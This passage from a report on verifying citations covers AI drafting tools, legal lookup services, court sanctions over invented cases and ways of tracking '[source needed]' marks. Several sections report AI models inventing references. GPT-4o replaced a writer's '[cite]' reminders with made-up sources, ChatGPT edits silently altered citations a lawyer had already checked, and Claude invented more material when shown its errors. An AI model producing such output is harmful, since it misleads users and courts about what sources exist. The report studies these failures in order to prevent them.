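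Copying did not make the model any less likely to choose the wrong paper, which happened about one time in six with every method. Copying then produces an error-free entry for a paper the user did not mean, and that entry looks more trustworthy than "Smith, 2023". Szeider attributes these errors to descriptions that fit several papers. He expects fewer of them when the model can ask the user which paper they mean, which the test did not allow.

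His test also leaves out the most important case for candidates from memory, a paper that does not exist. All 104 papers were in DBLP, so the model never had to search for an invented one. Given an invented paper by Smith, it might report that it found nothing, or it might pick the most similar real paper by a Smith. A tool that copies records should therefore let the model reject all the search results and keep the placeholder.

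### Real papers that do not support the claim

None of the systems above checks whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues believe that real references that do not support the claim are more common than invented ones and harder to detect. They say that reliable methods for finding these mismatches are still under development.

The lecturer's tool could copy an accurate record of a paper by the wrong Smith, about how students read error messages. If it then deleted the placeholder, the draft would no longer show that someone still needs to check the source against the claim.

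The mark should change after a successful existence check instead of disappearing:

> Missing brackets and semicolons cause many first compilation failures [source needed: counts of error types in compiler logs; found in DBLP, not yet read: Smith, 2023].

A table of error types in the paper would quickly settle the matter. The abstract might not, because a paper can mention compiler errors in its abstract without reporting counts.

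A model with access to the full text could shorten the support check by pointing to the passage it relies on. Software could then copy that passage from the paper, for the same reason that it copies the bibliography entry. The lecturer would compare one passage with one sentence, but would still have to judge whether a result from one course supports a claim about beginners in general.

### False references that acquire their own index entries

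A false reference can become easier to find once people have cited it, because Google Scholar lists some works found only in other papers' reference lists. When Zhao and colleagues looked up their unmatched references there, they found entries that they could not link to any real publication but that other papers already cited. The rate of such entries has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied.

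An existence check that accepts any matching title would approve these references. For example, Tong and colleagues describe a supposed 2023 preprint, *A survey on efficient deployment of large language models*, attributed to Chen Zhu and others. Its identifier belongs to a different paper, which compares traditional and model-based search. No bibliographic record has the title, but web pages repeat the reference. With GPT-5.6 Luna, CiteAudit accepted the reference and pointed to a page that reproduced the title and authors. CiteAnchor rejected it because the identifier led to another paper and no page described the work itself.

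A working identifier is also weak evidence that a reference is real. Among the 171 false references with no identifiable source, 39 included an arXiv identifier. Of these, 35 led to a real paper, but never to one with the cited title. Software has to compare the paper with the reference, not just check that the link opens.

The best protection is to accept only a record of the work itself, such as a publisher's page, a library entry or the full text. CiteAudit's instructions tell the model to reject a reference when the only evidence is another paper's bibliography, but CiteAudit still accepted the preprint. CiteAnchor excludes Google Scholar entries that come only from reference lists before it judges a paper, so the decision does not depend on the model following an instruction.

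This rule will also exclude some real works, such as an old report that appears online only in other works' references. Zhao and colleagues instead treated a title as valid if several papers cited it consistently. Their rule suits an estimate meant to be conservative, but it accepts a false reference that has been copied often. The stricter rule is safer in a draft because the old report stays marked as unresolved, and the user can still find it in a library.

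## Checking legal citations

A citation to a court case gives the volume and page where the decision begins, so a checker can look there to see whether the case exists instead of comparing titles. The remaining checks require the text of the decision, and in the United States some of the necessary material is behind a paywall.

The evidence comes from finished court filings, documents written by chatbots and test passages with planted errors. None of it concerns drafts with placeholders, but it shows which gaps a user could fill and which tools they could use.

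### The parts of a case citation

A typical citation reads:

> *Park v. Kim*, 91 F.4th 610, 615 (2d Cir. 2024)

*Park v. Kim* is the case name. "91 F.4th 610" means page 610 in volume 91 of the Federal Reporter, fourth series. A reporter is a series of volumes that publishes court decisions. The number 615 is the page the writer relies on, which lawyers call the pincite. The brackets contain the court, which is the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, and the year.

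A database can show whether any decision begins at the cited volume and page. Someone then has to compare the name, court and year with the decision found there, because a model may give an invented case the volume and page of a real one. Checking the pincite requires a copy that shows the printed page numbers. Someone also has to read the decision to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

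### How often ChatGPT invents cases

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight models, each of which was the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The Princeton team collected court filings with AI-invented citations and worked out prompts that could have produced those filings. One prompt is a request for an objection, supported by "relevant cases", to a judge's recommendation against waiving court fees for a plaintiff who cannot afford them.

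The models answered 92 such prompts and produced over 8,000 case citations, which the team checked in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, and Westlaw, a commercial one. The team counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the volume and page given. For example, one citation gave 995 F.2d 348 for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* begins on that page.

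The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to attribute to chance. The models averaged about eleven citations per document. At GPT-5.1's rate, about half of documents with eleven citations would contain at least one fabricated case, if each citation were equally likely to be false.

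Newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which may be one reason for the rise. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations, compared with a median of 105 for one GPT-4o model. Little-cited cases may suit an argument better, but a model is less likely to reproduce their details correctly, and they take longer to check.

The paper's example prompts ask for cases without inviting the model to leave any out, so the rates do not show what a model would do if it could mark a gap. GPT-5.1 is also no longer recent. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Terra, a later OpenAI model, invented only 0.2% of the Thai statute sections it cited from memory. It may do better than GPT-5.1 on American cases, but a case citation has more parts that must match than a statute citation does.

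### CourtListener's citation lookup

Free Law Project, the American non-profit behind CourtListener, launched a citation lookup service as a safeguard for people who write legal texts with AI. At the launch, Free Law Project (2024) reported nearly ten million citations in its database. The current documentation, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, gives 18.1 million.

A user or program sends up to 64,000 characters of text, or about 50 pages. The software picks out the case citations, looks up as many as 250 of them and returns a numeric code for each. The last column of the table lists a suggested action for a drafting tool to take on each result.

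| Code | Meaning | Example from the documentation | What to do with the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Found | 576 U.S. 644 | Compare the name, then read the decision |
| 300 | Several matches | 1 H. 150, which fits a case in Ohio and one in Hawaii | Choose by name, or keep it unresolved |
| 400 | Unknown reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 | Look for a typing error, otherwise drop it |
| 404 | Not found | 1 U.S. 200 | Keep it unresolved |
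| 429 | Not looked up | Any citation after the 250th | Send it again |

A 200 response does not confirm the name of the case. From the documentation's example, "Obergefell v. Hodges (576 U.S. 644)", the software extracts only the part in brackets. The false *Grand Jury Subpoenas* citation would therefore also get a 200 if CourtListener has the decision at that page. The response includes the name of the decision CourtListener found, so a drafting tool can compare the two names.

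A 404 does not show that a case is invented. In one of the Princeton tests, GPT-5 looked up "130 S. Ct. 608", taken from a shortened citation to *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, and got a 404 because page 608 is in the middle of the decision. It then tried page 599, where the decision begins, and found the case.

Typing errors can cause failed lookups too. Liu and colleagues' checking software found more than ten mistakes in briefs filed before 2022, such as volume 216 in place of 276. Judges may treat these errors differently from invented cases. In a New York case reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the judge fined a lawyer $2,500 for fabricated cases but did not count citations that were correct except for a wrong volume, page or name. A mark in a draft should record which part of the citation failed, because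 a wrong digit is easier to fix than a case that does not exist.

The service does not cover statutes or law journals, so references to these need a different check. It also skips "id." and "supra", short forms that refer back to an earlier citation. Free Law Project's *Legal APIs and Data* describes a connector that lets AI assistants query CourtListener directly, so a model can look up candidate citations before it returns the draft.

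### Five kinds of error in LePhantomCite

To measure how well models check citations, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 passages. They took 1,000 from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are summaries of court decisions that language models wrote for an earlier study. The team checked these against Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

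There are five kinds of error: a citation to a case that doesn't exist, a name that belongs to a different case, a wrong pincite, a quotation with a word or two changed, and a false account of what the court decided. GPT-5 checked 390 test passages with access to CourtListener and web search, taking up to 30 steps per passage. The team also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, with the Opus 4.8 model. The table shows the share of errors each system found.

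| Error | What reveals it | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A lookup | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | A lookup and a comparison of names | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | A copy with official page numbers | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | The text of the decision | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented decision | A reading of the decision | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The perfect score for non-existent citations probably overstates GPT-5's ability to detect invented ones. The team created these citations with reporters that do not exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", so a lookup service can reject them outright. It is harder to distinguish an invented case in a real reporter from a real case that the database lacks.

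GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 47.6% of the individual items it flagged, such as case names or quotations, matched a planted or known error, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain errors, far more than the share GPT-5.1 fabricated, so false alarms could make up an even larger share of the flags in an ordinary draft.

The checks were also slow. GPT-5 averaged about 17 steps per passage, although half of the passages contained no more than two case citations. It reached the 30-step limit on more than a third of the passages. A quarter of the missed errors that the team examined occurred because the model ran out of steps. In other cases, it stopped before checking every citation. A drafting tool should therefore remove a placeholder only when a check has confirmed the citation, not when the check has merely found no error.

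### What only paid databases can settle

Pincites are hard to check mostly because page numbers are missing. The team had replaced the right page with an earlier one from the same decision, so catching the error requires knowing exactly where each printed page ends. Commercial publishers set those page breaks, and free databases often omit them. In the *Mohawk* test, GPT-5 confirmed the case and both quotations but left pages 608–09 pending because CourtListener's copy had no page markers.

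The team's earlier summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson), reported that GPT-5 found 97.1% of wrong names but only 18.2% of wrong pincites (references to specific pages). The revised paper gives higher figures of 100% for names and 52.8%, plus or minus 16 points, for pincites.

Some decisions don't appear in a reporter volume and are usually cited by a Westlaw or Lexis number, such as "2006 WL 644442". CourtListener may lack the decision, or hold it without that number. Of 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from real briefs, 2,854 had no match in CourtListener, and most of those were Westlaw or Lexis citations. GPT-5 found the 2006 decision quoted in another court document and accepted it as real. The quotation is reasonable evidence that the case exists, but it is no substitute for the decision itself,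 because one document can copy another's mistake.

Models differ in how often they mistake a missing record for a false citation. The test passages contained about 130 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. The worst models flagged about two-thirds of them as false, GPT-5 about a quarter, and Claude Code 11%. Claude Code often searched for the decision by its content, which can confirm that the case exists but not that its Westlaw number is correct.

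CourtListener also does not show whether a later court has overruled a decision. A real case that supports the draft's claim can therefore no longer be the law. Commercial databases track overruled decisions, but Liu and colleagues report that they routinely charge up to $100 per query.

### A lookup and a second opinion from AI

A lawyer who cannot reach a database may have another AI program review the citations instead. In a trademark suit in New York, a lawyer for one defendant, Affable Avenue, filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had not checked the citations himself. He told the court that he had found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, using the research service vLex, the citation checker Paxton AI and then AI again.

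In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla did not believe a lawyer's claim that the review had introduced the errors. She added that even if his whole account were true, he would have broken the rules by citing cases he had not read. He had also admitted to another lawyer that his tools did not verify Westlaw citations.

After the court's first warnings, he filed another brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC*, supposedly at 908 F.3d 49 on appeal and at 44 F. Supp. 3d 1 in the lower court. The appeal citation leads to the middle of a criminal case, and the lower-court citation leads to a decision about pet stores. Looking up either citation and comparing the case names would have exposed the error.

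In his defence, he produced a Google Scholar search that listed a real case with almost the same name. That case had a different volume and page number, and concerned credit reporting, not the New York consumer law he was discussing. The lecturer's search for Smith could go wrong in the same way.

On 5 February 2026, Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the client lost without a ruling on its arguments. On 9 October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the false citations (National Law Review, 2026). Failla reasoned that courts depend on opposing lawyers to find such errors, and that this attorney had saved the court considerable time.

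A lookup produces a record that the lawyer can open. Without a lookup, a second model gives only another judgement and may repeat the first model's errors. AI review is more useful when it includes a search. GPT-5 found 63.1% of the errors in LePhantomCite without tools and 82.8% with them. In Akarajaradwong and colleagues' Thai statute tests, the rate of invented citations among models with a search tool depended on whether they used it. A mark should therefore give the record that the checker found, not just say "Reviewed by AI", which would have been true of all 14 false cases if the lawyer's account is right.

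### One legal sentence from gap to citation

Suppose a model is drafting a memo for a New York law firm and has no checked authority for a sentence about lawyers' duties. It starts with a described gap:

> Lawyers must read the cases they cite [source needed: a federal appeals court decision on Rule 11, which covers what a lawyer certifies by filing a document].

The model recalls a case that may fit and adds it as an unverified candidate. It leaves out the pincite, which would be the hardest part to check:

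> Lawyers must read the cases they cite [source needed: a federal appeals court decision on Rule 11; from memory, not checked: *Park v. Kim*, 91 F.4th 610 (2d Cir. 2024)].

The software sends "91 F.4th 610" to CourtListener. If the result is a 404, the candidate stays in the draft as unresolved. If the lookup returns a case with a different name, the model should remove the candidate and keep the gap. If the name, court and year all match, the existence check is complete and the mark changes:

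> Lawyers must read the cases they cite [source needed: a federal appeals court decision on Rule 11; found in CourtListener, not yet read: *Park v. Kim*, 91 F.4th 610 (2d Cir. 2024)].

A lawyer still has to check whether the decision supports the sentence in the memo. The lawyer opens the decision and finds the passage that requires attorneys to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they use. This passage supports the memo's sentence, but a broader sentence about everyone who files court papers would need further authority, because the passage concerns attorneys.

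If the free copy has no page numbers, the lawyer can look for another decision that quotes the passage. Failla's opinion places it on page 615. This is a sensible way to find a page, but only after reading *Park v. Kim* itself. Failla's reliance on the case in February 2026 also suggests that it was still good law then, although a search in a commercial database would be more thorough. The finished sentence no longer needs a mark:

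> Lawyers must read the cases they cite. *Park v. Kim*, 91 F.4th 610, 615 (2d Cir. 2024).

### Litigants without a lawyer

A gap marked "verify" helps only someone who can verify it. People who represent themselves in court often have no access to Westlaw or Lexis, and Liu and colleagues cite judges who found that many of these litigants do not know a chatbot can invent cases. Affable's lawyer complained about the cost of databases but admitted that he could have used public accounts at a bar association library. A litigant who works during the day or lives far from a law library may not be able to do that.

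Such a litigant can still do some of the checking. Free Law Project (2015) introduced a citation finder that opens the matching case on CourtListener, or lists the possibilities if there are several. A person without legal training can use it to discover that a case does not exist or has a different name. It is much harder to confirm a page number, find a decision cited only by its Westlaw number, or learn that a later court overruled a case.

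A tool that drafts for these users should run the lookup itself and prefer cases with a free full text. Its marks should also explain the remaining check in ordinary language:

> [source needed: *Park v. Kim* is in CourtListener, but nobody has read it for this draft. Open the free copy and find the part about reading cases before citing them. If you cannot find it, remove the case.]

If the only candidate case is in a paid database, the model should say so in the mark and suggest a law library. A user who cannot get to one should leave the case out of the filing, however plausible it looks. Failla held Affable's lawyer to the same rule, that he should not have used a citation if he could not verify it.

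CanLII, a free database, has generally complete coverage of Canadian court decisions since 2001, and an Ontario tribunal described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII does not allow automated access by AI agents, so a Canadian drafting tool would have to leave that search to the user.

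## What happens to the marks after the draft is handed over

A mark protects readers only while it stays in the draft, and a draft usually changes after the chatbot's reply. The lecturer may shorten the paragraph, ask a second chatbot to polish it and paste the result into a handout. The mark can disappear at any of these steps, or it can stay in the text and end up in print.

Flag loss happens when a mark is removed, overwritten or overlooked before anyone has found and checked a source. Another model may fill the gap with a reference. The user may delete the mark but keep the claim, or accept a candidate source without checking it. The mark may also go unnoticed and appear in the finished text. Deleting the claim along with its mark is not flag loss, because the unsupported claim is gone too.

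Nobody has published a rate for any of these outcomes. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from court cases and papers with false references. Only one of the cases below demonstrably had a placeholder in the draft, and a person had typed it, not a model. Cases also come to light only when someone notices an error, and a user who deletes a mark from a sentence that happens to be true leaves no error to notice.

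### A placeholder that GPT-4o replaced

The clearest example of a flag being lost comes from a lawsuit over a Minnesota law against deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people. The law forbids spreading them to harm a political candidate or influence an election. The state's attorney general defended it with a written declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor who studies misinformation. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), Hancock filed the declaration on 1 November 2024 and an explanation of its errors on 27 November.

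Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes Hancock's explanation. He outlined the declaration in Microsoft Word, with bullet points for each section, and typed "[cite]" in two places to remind himself to add an academic reference later. He then pasted the bullet points into GPT-4o and asked it to draft a short paragraph from them. In one set of points, as he recalled, he wrote that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos, that such videos draw on several senses, and that they exploit cognitive biases when they show public figures doing things they never did. The last point ended with "[cite]".

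GPT-4o wrote the two paragraphs and put an invented reference in place of each reminder. Hancock believes the model took his note as a command. He pasted the paragraphs back into Word and went on editing. With both reminders gone, he overlooked the invented references and forgot to add the real ones.

He knew the right source in both cases. One was his own 2021 article, which he had cited two paragraphs earlier. If the mark had stayed in the draft, he could have filled the gap in a minute. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement* (2024) reports that GPT-4o also introduced an error into the author list of a third, real study.

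Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on the declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison* on 10 January 2025. She called Hancock's explanation plausible and did not believe he had cited fake sources on purpose. She still excluded his testimony and did not let the state file a corrected declaration, because citing them "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was troubled that Hancock usually validates the citations in his academic articles with reference software but had not done so here. She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output.

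The account rests on Hancock's memory of prompts he could not recall exactly, and he gave it while explaining a mistake to a court. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might leave the note alone or search for a source. But the note would still be ambiguous, because "cite" is a verb and reads like an instruction inside a request for a paragraph. "[source needed: counts of error types in compiler logs]" reads less like one, though a model could still fill it in to produce a finished paragraph. If that model had a search tool and found a real paper, the draft would be better, but it would no longer show that nobody had read the paper.

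Drafts probably often pass through a second model. Xu and colleagues collected 94 valid responses from researchers in the survey that accompanies GhostCite. Of the 75 respondents who said they use AI tools for research, all but one use them to polish text. About 47% do so for difficult paragraphs, 29% for almost every sentence and 23% only for final proofreading. Final proofreading carries its own risk for marks, because an author may search the draft for open marks before having a model proofread it.

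Small losses add up over repeated edits. If each pass through a model preserves a given mark with probability k, the mark survives n passes with probability kⁿ. If k were 0.95, a figure chosen only for illustration, a mark would have a 77% chance of surviving five passes, and a draft that began with twelve marks would lose between two and three of them on average.

### Editing that alters checked citations

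A model can also damage references that were left unmarked because a person had already checked them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *ChatGPT Editing Adding Hallucinations to Otherwise Accurate Material?* (2026) quotes a Connecticut Supreme Court decision in *Tov Realty LLC v. Suarez*. A lawyer had researched his filings in LexisNexis and used its citation checker to verify the citations and quotations in his rough drafts. He then pasted the drafts into ChatGPT to improve their organisation and writing. ChatGPT added some case citations and altered others.

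The lawyer and his colleagues reviewed the resulting text but did not recheck the citations. The legal propositions were still correct, so nothing prompted them to. Outside groups that had joined the case found the errors. The court ordered the lawyer to take six extra hours of legal education and told him and his firm to donate $1,000 each to a training institute.

A lawyer in another case gave a similar account in a declaration quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025). The lawyer said they had found authorities on Westlaw and then used Microsoft's Copilot to fix grammar, spelling and badly phrased sentences.

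Neither draft is known to have contained placeholders, but both cases are relevant to marked gaps. Removing a mark after confirming that a reference exists assumes that the citation will stay the same, and any later pass through a model can change it. The Volokh Conspiracy recommends checking every citation again after the edit, or asking the model for suggestions and entering the good ones by hand. Entering edits by hand would also have protected Hancock's reminders, since he would have had to delete them himself.

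### Quotation marks deleted, claims kept

When a user deletes a mark but keeps the claim, the finished text shows no sign of the gap, so direct evidence of such deletions is scarce. The closest parallel is a Delaware case about the payment of legal expenses, in which quotation marks were deleted.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, an order of 1 July, Lori Will (2026), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes a brief that the plaintiffs' lawyers had revised with a generative AI tool. They filed it on 22 January 2026. Five days later, their opponents pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in it. The plaintiffs' side filed a corrected brief the next day, which removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements.

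One of them cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries (people who manage something on behalf of others) almost always have a financial stake aligned with the body they serve. The case is real, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain this principle. A day after the correction, the plaintiffs' lawyer told the court that the cited authorities were real and supported the arguments.

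A false quotation is easy to catch because a reader can search the decision for the exact words. Without quotation marks, the same sentence is a paraphrase, and a reader has to go through the whole decision to show that it is wrong. Similarly, once "[source needed]" is deleted, the lecturer's sentence about missing brackets looks like common knowledge, and a colleague has no reason to ask where it comes from.

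The parallel is imperfect because the quotation marks were not meant as a warning. But the lawyer already knew the passages were faulty, and the correction changed only their form. A user who finds an open mark an hour before a deadline faces a similar choice between deleting the mark and finding a source, with less pressure from an opposing party to find one.

The Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) describes Will's ruling of 13 November. She ordered the partner who had signed the brief to pay a $2,500 fine himself. She held that a lawyer who learns of such errors has to read the cited decisions and correct the text, and that it is "not enough to remove quotation marks". She also rejected the argument that the cases were real and the propositions roughly in line with general law.

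The ruling also gives some idea of how much a written policy can do. The partner's firm had barred unapproved AI tools in 2023. Since July 2025 its policy had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its ethics training. Because of these measures, Will did not sanction the firm. But the partner, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had used a tool he was piloting that the firm had not approved for general use. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Krebs (2026), in *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*, reports that Will found he lacked care in failing to verify the brief.

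Users are sometimes right to delete a mark, because a model may mark a sentence that needs no source, such as a definition or the author's own result. A study that counted every deleted mark as a failure would overstate the failure rate.

### Replacements accepted on trust

The Louisiana lawyer fined in May 2026 had better guidance than a model's marks, because his clerk had identified specific errors in Claude's draft. He "confronted Claude with the identified errors", and Claude invented more material, according to the order in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

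The lawyer responded to a warning that named the exact passage, but he treated his response as the end of the matter. The new text had no marks, so the problem looked solved, although nobody had compared the text with the decisions it cited. When a model replaces a reference that failed a check, the replacement is also unverified and needs its own label. Judge Edwards wrote that ignorance of AI's risks is "no longer an excuse", but The Straits Times reports that he still granted part of the motion. The lawyer promised that a person with a law degree would check every citation and quotation in future filings.

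One case cannot show how common this is. The survey by Xu and colleagues gives a rough idea of researchers' habits:

| Habit or experience | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Paste bibliography entries without checking them | 41.5% | 94 authors |
| Cite papers suggested by AI without reading them | 17.3% | 75 AI users |
| Meet invented references often or very often | 41.3% | 75 AI users |
| Do not check references thoroughly when reviewing | 76.7% | 30 reviewers |
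| Have never suspected a fake reference in a submission | 80.0% | 30 reviewers |

The second row comes closest to accepting an unverified candidate, and its figure is much lower than the first row's. Nearly three-quarters of respondents get their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button. These references usually describe real works, even when some details are wrong, whereas a paper suggested by a chatbot may not exist.

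These percentages count people, not references, so 17.3% is not the rate at which flags are lost. A researcher who cites one unread suggestion a year counts the same as one who does it every week. The true shares may also be higher, because people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys. Xu and colleagues point to this problem, citing the 86.7% who said they verify references. They also write in their discussion that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates, but the survey results they present include no such comparison.

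The survey did not cover labelled candidates. Someone who pastes a reference without checking it may behave differently when it is labelled "from memory, not checked". Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same draft, one with the labels and one without, and counting how many invented candidates each group leaves in.

### Unfinished references in print

Some unfinished references reach publication because nobody removes or completes them. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers that the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. GPTZero supplied the data after its software scanned 4,841 accepted papers and its staff confirmed the results by hand.

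Ansari gave each citation a main category and a secondary one. Unfilled text was the main category for two citations and the secondary category for four more. One of the first two listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a title, the year 2023, and a note that the web address or arXiv number was "to be updated". Three to five reviewers had read each paper containing these citations.

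The figure of two in a hundred is a share of fabricated citations, so it does not measure how often marks survive into print. GPTZero looked for references that it could not verify, so its data would not include a sentence in the body of a paper that ended in "[source needed]". Ansari also did all the coding himself. He assumes that a language model failed to complete its template, but an author could have typed "to be updated" as a reminder and forgotten about it.

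A mark left in print embarrasses the author more than it harms the reader, who can see that something is missing. When a mark is lost in other ways, the reader sees a finished sentence or a normal reference. But a mark left in print can be mistaken for a fabricated citation. Both GPTZero's list and Ansari's analysis counted the "Firstname Lastname" entry as one because it had a title and a year. A mark that only describes the missing source could not be mistaken for an invented citation, because it names no work.

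### Safeguards in the draft

The simplest safeguard is to search the draft for open marks before handing it in. This works well for overlooked marks if they share a fixed wording. A careful search would also include common placeholder text, such as "Firstname", "to be updated" or an identifier ending in "XXXX".

A search that finds no marks does not prove that the user has resolved them all. Hancock's declaration would have passed a search for "[cite]" because GPT-4o had removed both marks.

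A missing mark shows up only against a count, like the one that Orchestra Research's instructions require, and a separate list of unresolved sources can keep that count up to date. It should stay outside the text that goes to the editing model, and give each mark a number, the claim it belongs to and its current status. If the draft has received M marks in all, the number missing is

missing = M − R − C − O,

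where R is the number of marks that the user resolved with a checked source, C the number that went when the user removed the claim, and O the number still open in the draft. Suppose that a draft began with twelve marks, and that five now have checked sources, one went with its claim and four are still open. The list then shows that two have disappeared, and which two. For Hancock, it would have had entries for paragraphs 19 and 21, both unresolved, and he could have seen that the draft had references there that he had not added.

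If the user ticks off an entry in the list just because the draft now has a reference in that place, the list will show the gap as resolved even if the reference doesn't support the claim. Each resolved entry should therefore record where the user found the source and which passage supports the claim. Researchers could also use numbered marks to measure flag loss, by handing out marked drafts, collecting the final versions and working out what happened to each mark.

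Software can also keep the marks away from the editing model. It replaces each mark and each checked citation with a neutral code such as REF07 before sending the text, and restores them when the text comes back. The model never receives a phrase like "[cite]" that it could treat as a command, and it cannot alter a volume number or an author's name. If a code is missing from the returned text, the software can stop and report it. But the model may move a code to a different sentence, leaving a source beside a claim it does not support. Comparing the two versions would reveal this, but would take up some of the time the model saved.

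Authors who write in LaTeX can make an open mark harder to ignore. A citation key without a bibliography entry only triggers a warning, and LaTeX still produces the PDF. An author who uses a `\sourceneeded` command for gaps can change its definition for the final version:

`\newcommand{\sourceneeded}[1]{\PackageError{draft}{Source needed: #1}{}}`

If each mark is a LaTeX command that raises an error, LaTeX reports an error at every open mark, and it produces no PDF if the author has set it to stop at errors. This check catches only marks that are still in the file, and an author in a hurry may be tempted to delete the command instead of finding the source.

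The table compares three of these checks with the existence check that many tools now offer. The entries are based on how each check works, because nobody has tested the checks on marked drafts.

| What happened to the mark | Search for marks | LaTeX error | Separate list | Existence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in the text | Found | Found | Found | Only if it looks like a reference |
| Deleted, claim kept | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed |
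| Filled by a model | Missed | Missed | Found | Found if the reference is fabricated |
| Candidate accepted unchecked | Missed | Missed | Found if the list asks for the supporting passage | Found if the candidate is fabricated |

The separate list is the most thorough option but takes the most work. It is probably too much for the lecturer's three gaps, which fit on one screen. It is worth the effort for a thesis or a court brief that several people and models will edit.

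### Screening at submission and arXiv's ban

Conferences and preprint servers can check a paper when it arrives, whether or not its authors did. Xu and colleagues report that the chairs of ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference, issued guidelines warning authors about fabricated citations. According to Ansari, GPTZero found more than 50 invented references in papers under review for that conference. Reviewers had given some of these papers an average rating of 8 out of 10.

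Ansari wants NeurIPS, ICLR and similar conferences to check the references in every submission automatically, as many already do for plagiarism. Authors would receive the results before peer review and could correct their errors. Reviewers would look more closely at papers with references that the software could not verify. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 70.2% of researchers strongly favoured automatic checks at submission, 26.6% answered "maybe" and 3.2% were opposed. In the same survey, 91.5% saw citation accuracy as mainly the author's responsibility.

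Screening of this kind would have caught Hancock's two invented articles, but not the corrected brief in *Leiske*, which cited real cases for claims they don't support. It also can't detect a deleted mark, because the claim has no reference for the software to look up. A conference could easily add a search for open marks, which would have caught "Firstname Lastname".

The check should also come before the paper first goes online. Ansari found a reference to a nonexistent 2022 article on depth estimation in a NeurIPS paper and traced it to the first version of another preprint. The reference was corrected in later versions of that preprint, but the NeurIPS paper still had the false one. He suspects that a language model learned it from the early version and repeated it, though a person could also have copied it.

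In May 2026, arXiv introduced a one-year ban on authors for fabricated references and leftover chatbot instructions. The ban is a good reason for authors to check any unverified candidate reference in a draft. Looking one up takes a few minutes, while publishing one that turns out to be invented could stop them from submitting for a year.

The incentive is less helpful when a gap names no source. "[source needed]" is not a fabricated reference, and an author could argue that it is not a chatbot's instruction either. A longer mark such as "Remove the claim if none supports it" is useful in a draft but harder to defend in a published paper, where it looks just like a leftover chatbot instruction. A cautious author will want to remove every such mark before submission.

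The author can resolve the marks or delete them. Resolving twelve would take three hours at the 15 minutes per reference that Wikipedia's campaign organisers allowed, while deleting them takes about a minute. The ban does not penalise a claim without a source, so deleting the marks may be the safest choice for the author but the worst for readers, who would be better off seeing the gaps.

arXiv could reduce this temptation by returning a paper for completion, without a penalty, when software finds an open placeholder, and keeping the ban for invented references and for chatbot text that shows nobody read the paper. Authors could then leave a mark in place until they had dealt with it, knowing that an oversight would delay the paper by a few days rather than get them banned for a year. Some would still delete their marks to avoid the delay, and only a reviewer who asked for a source would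 notice.

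## Whether a marked gap serves the user better than a refusal or an invented source

A draft with marked gaps can be more useful than a refusal and safer than a draft with invented sources, even though some marks will disappear before anyone finds a source. With marked gaps, the lecturer gets a usable paragraph and can see how much sourcing is left to do. A refusal leaves the lecturer to write the paragraph, and invented sources hide the gaps by presenting nonexistent works as real.

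None of the studies below compares marked gaps, refusals, and invented sources. They cover refusals of unsafe requests, doctors who use AI predictions, and requests for help with research misconduct, so they are only indirect evidence about marked gaps.

### What a refusal costs

Users dislike flat refusals much more than partial answers. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated chatbot replies to requests that could be harmless or harmful, such as one for classic jokes. Each participant played a user with a given motive and saw several kinds of reply. Flat refusals got the worst ratings for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. A partial answer lowered these ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested another topic fell in between.

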